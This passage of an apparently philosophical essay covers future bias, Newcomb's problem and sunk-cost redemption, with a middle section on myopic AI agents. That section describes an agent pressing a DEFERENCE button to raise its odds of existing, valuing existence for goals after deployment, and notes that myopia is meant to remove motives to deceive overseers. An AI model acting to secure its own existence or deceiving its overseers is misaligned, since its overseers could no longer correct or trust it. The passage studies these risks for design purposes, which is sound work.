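This gives an evidential captive who counts past shocks a reason not to look at a tally of them. If she looks, she will refuse, and her refusal is evidence that she has had 10,100 shocks. She would accept up to 97 extra shocks to avoid looking. But the egoist with a bounded utility was willing to give up a little to learn about their forgotten childhood. Before giving an evidential agent a record of its past, a designer should check whether the agent would accept a loss to avoid reading it.

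### What people choose

*Future bias in action* tested people online with a version of the story in which one of the Predictors watches the captive choose, travels back a week and reports her choice. Accepting the last shock therefore causes her to have had fewer before it. Other participants read that the aliens had assigned them at random to one of two schedules of shocks. They couldn't affect which one they got, and said which they hoped it was.

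People showed significantly less future bias when a hypothetical time machine let them affect the past. They also showed less when the painful past contained 100 extra shocks than when both options had the same total. But considerable bias remained in every version, and participants tended to regard their future-biased preferences as correct. The researchers conclude that people care less about the past partly because they believe they can't affect it. If evolution had simply fixed this attitude, being able to affect the past should have made no difference.

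The researchers excluded 719 of the 1462 participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question, so the story was evidently hard to follow. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* notes that the study didn't find a majority willing to take the extra shock, and suggests that after thousands of shocks a few more might hardly seem worse.

The same paper proposes a case with smaller numbers. A volunteer can't remember yesterday, and experimenters with a time machine ask whether she will accept 1 unit of pain tomorrow. If she accepts, they will go back and give her 5 units yesterday; if she declines, 7. Someone who gives past pain more than half the weight of future pain should accept. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* defends accepting but predicts that readers will disagree. Dorsey, who defends future bias, thinks few people would choose a less painful operation today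 to undo a ten-hour one yesterday.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports little or no correlation between taking both of Newcomb's boxes and being future-biased. We might expect one because the argument for taking both boxes resembles a common argument for future bias, since both rely on the premise that what is over shouldn't count. Most people took only the closed box in the first of the paper's two studies, but most took both in the second, which did more to rule out backward causation. Some people who seem to reason evidentially may therefore just suspect that their choice affects the prediction.

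### Rewarding a predecessor

*notes on can you control the past*, a reply to the essay on Newcomb's problem, describes a more limited sense in which agents control the past. An agent may exist in several copies at different times, and its decision affects whatever comes after each copy. Some of those effects can precede other copies, but none can precede the first. A predictor doesn't need a complete copy of a person, since a model of her decision procedure may be enough. On this view, it would matter to the captive whether the Predictors forecast her choice by modelling how she decides.

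*Open Problems with Myopia* describes how such links could affect AI systems that care only about their reward in the present episode. Designers are interested in short-sighted agents because an agent that never gives up reward now for reward later should have no motive to deceive its overseers and wait for a better opportunity.

Suppose such an agent finds two buttons, labelled STOP and DEFERENCE. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent 1 unit of reward. DEFERENCE gives 10 units to the agent in the previous episode and takes 1 from the present agent. The present agent doesn't care about its predecessor's reward, so it seems that it should press STOP, unless its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. If the agent can't rule out being that simulation, it may press DEFERENCE to improve its chance of existing.

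The rewards in the example don't justify deferring by themselves. An agent that exists and defers gets −1, while one that never exists gets nothing. The agent has a reason to defer only if existing is worth more than 1 unit to it for other reasons, such as further rewards or a chance to pursue its goals after deployment. An agent that counted its predecessor's reward as part of its own history wouldn't need such a reason. If its choice determined its predecessor's reward, pressing DEFERENCE would add 9 units to its total and pressing STOP would add 1.

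In another example, which involves only rewards, pressing a button gives the present agent 1 unit and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. The agent knows that its predecessor faced the same button and reasoned in the same way. If both press, the present agent gets −9, and if neither presses, it gets 0. An evidential agent doesn't press, because pressing would be strong evidence that its predecessor pressed too. A causal agent presses, because its predecessor has already chosen. So an agent can treat its successor well without caring about the future. A designer who wants the agent to be short-sighted therefore has to specify its decision theory as well as its utility function.

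*Open Problems with Myopia* lists requirements for a suitable decision theory, such as refusing to cooperate with copies of the agent and refusing to pay for the sake of a simulation. Causal decision theory meets most of them. It fails the requirement that the agent never turn itself into a different kind of agent, because a causal agent that expects many such problems would do better to become one that cooperates and pays. A commenter thinks that current training methods, which reinforce individual actions, discourage agents from cooperating or paying in these cases. Methods that select whole policies might encourage it.

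### Redeeming a sacrifice

Later events may change the value of past ones, even if the past is settled and fully known. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues for this in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he considers someone who knows that others have made significant sacrifices for a valuable goal and who prefers that those sacrifices not be in vain. This person has a reason to achieve the goal beyond the goal's own value, because success would redeem the sacrifices.

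Suppose volunteers have put 100 units of effort into a village well. Finishing it would take 10 more units and bring future benefits worth 8. Someone who weighs only future effort and benefits would stop digging, but someone who also assigns 5 units of value to not wasting the volunteers' past effort would finish the well, for a net gain of 3.

According to the blog post *sunk cost fallacy* (2020), Kelly argues against the conventional view that people often honour sunk costs and are irrational to do so. But his argument doesn't excuse everyone who persists with a bad project. Someone who commits the sunk-cost fallacy keeps digging because 100 units have already gone into the well, whether or not finishing would do anything for the volunteers. If another village offers to finish the well using the volunteers' work, someone who wants to redeem that work can accept and go home, but someone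 merely attached to the investment still feels the need to dig.

*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) applies a similar distinction to a person's own past. It accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment is not a sunk cost if the person can still change its significance. Significance here means, roughly, how much the investment contributes to the person's excellence as an agent who pursues goals over time and responds to reasons.

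Honouring sunk costs can also be useful without redeeming anything. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who wants to be sure of going to a concert on Saturday and, knowing that they hate to waste money, buys the ticket on Friday. The ticket binds them to their plan, as the ropes bound Ulysses to the mast, and it can also convince a doubtful friend that they will go. This makes the habit useful, but it doesn't make the money already spent a reason to go. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) likewise expresses doubt that these strategic advantages show that honouring sunk costs is rational.

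Kelly's argument also needs an account of which past actions deserve to be redeemed. Crooked Timber gives the example of a baseball team that acquired a weak hitter before the season and would be foolish to play him every day to vindicate the decision. Kelly often calls the actions worth redeeming "sacrifices", but Crooked Timber asks what makes them worth redeeming.

An agent with whole-history utility can value redemption and still keep to its plans. If it had planned the well from the start, it would already have preferred "dig, then finish" to "dig, then stop" by the same 3 units. Someone who commits the sunk-cost fallacy may plan to stop if the remaining costs exceed the remaining benefits, but then keep digging anyway. A tester can therefore ask an agent before a project begins what it should do if the project goes badly, and compare the answer with what it later does.

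Redemption depends on more than the stock, because the agent has to remember which sacrifices people made and for what. But it doesn't have to count past value. A designer can record the 5 units on the date someone finishes the well, as part of the value of that event. An agent with restarting utility will then finish the well too, since those 5 units are still in the future when it decides.

The value of redemption needs a limit, however the designer records it. Suppose each attempt at some goal sacrifices 10 units and has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 20 units plus a fifth of everything sacrificed so far, including the latest attempt. If nobody has tried before, an attempt loses 7.8 units on average, so an agent that judges one attempt at a time doesn't start. If others have already sacrificed 400 units, an attempt gains 0.2 units on average, so the agent tries. If it fails,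 the next attempt gains 0.4 on average. Each failure raises the expected gain from trying again, so while the chance of success stays at 10%, the agent never has a reason to stop.

Anyone could recruit this agent by convincing it that people had already given 400 units to the cause. If the designer capped the value of redemption at 50 units, success would never be worth more than 70, and the agent would decline every attempt, however much others had sacrificed.
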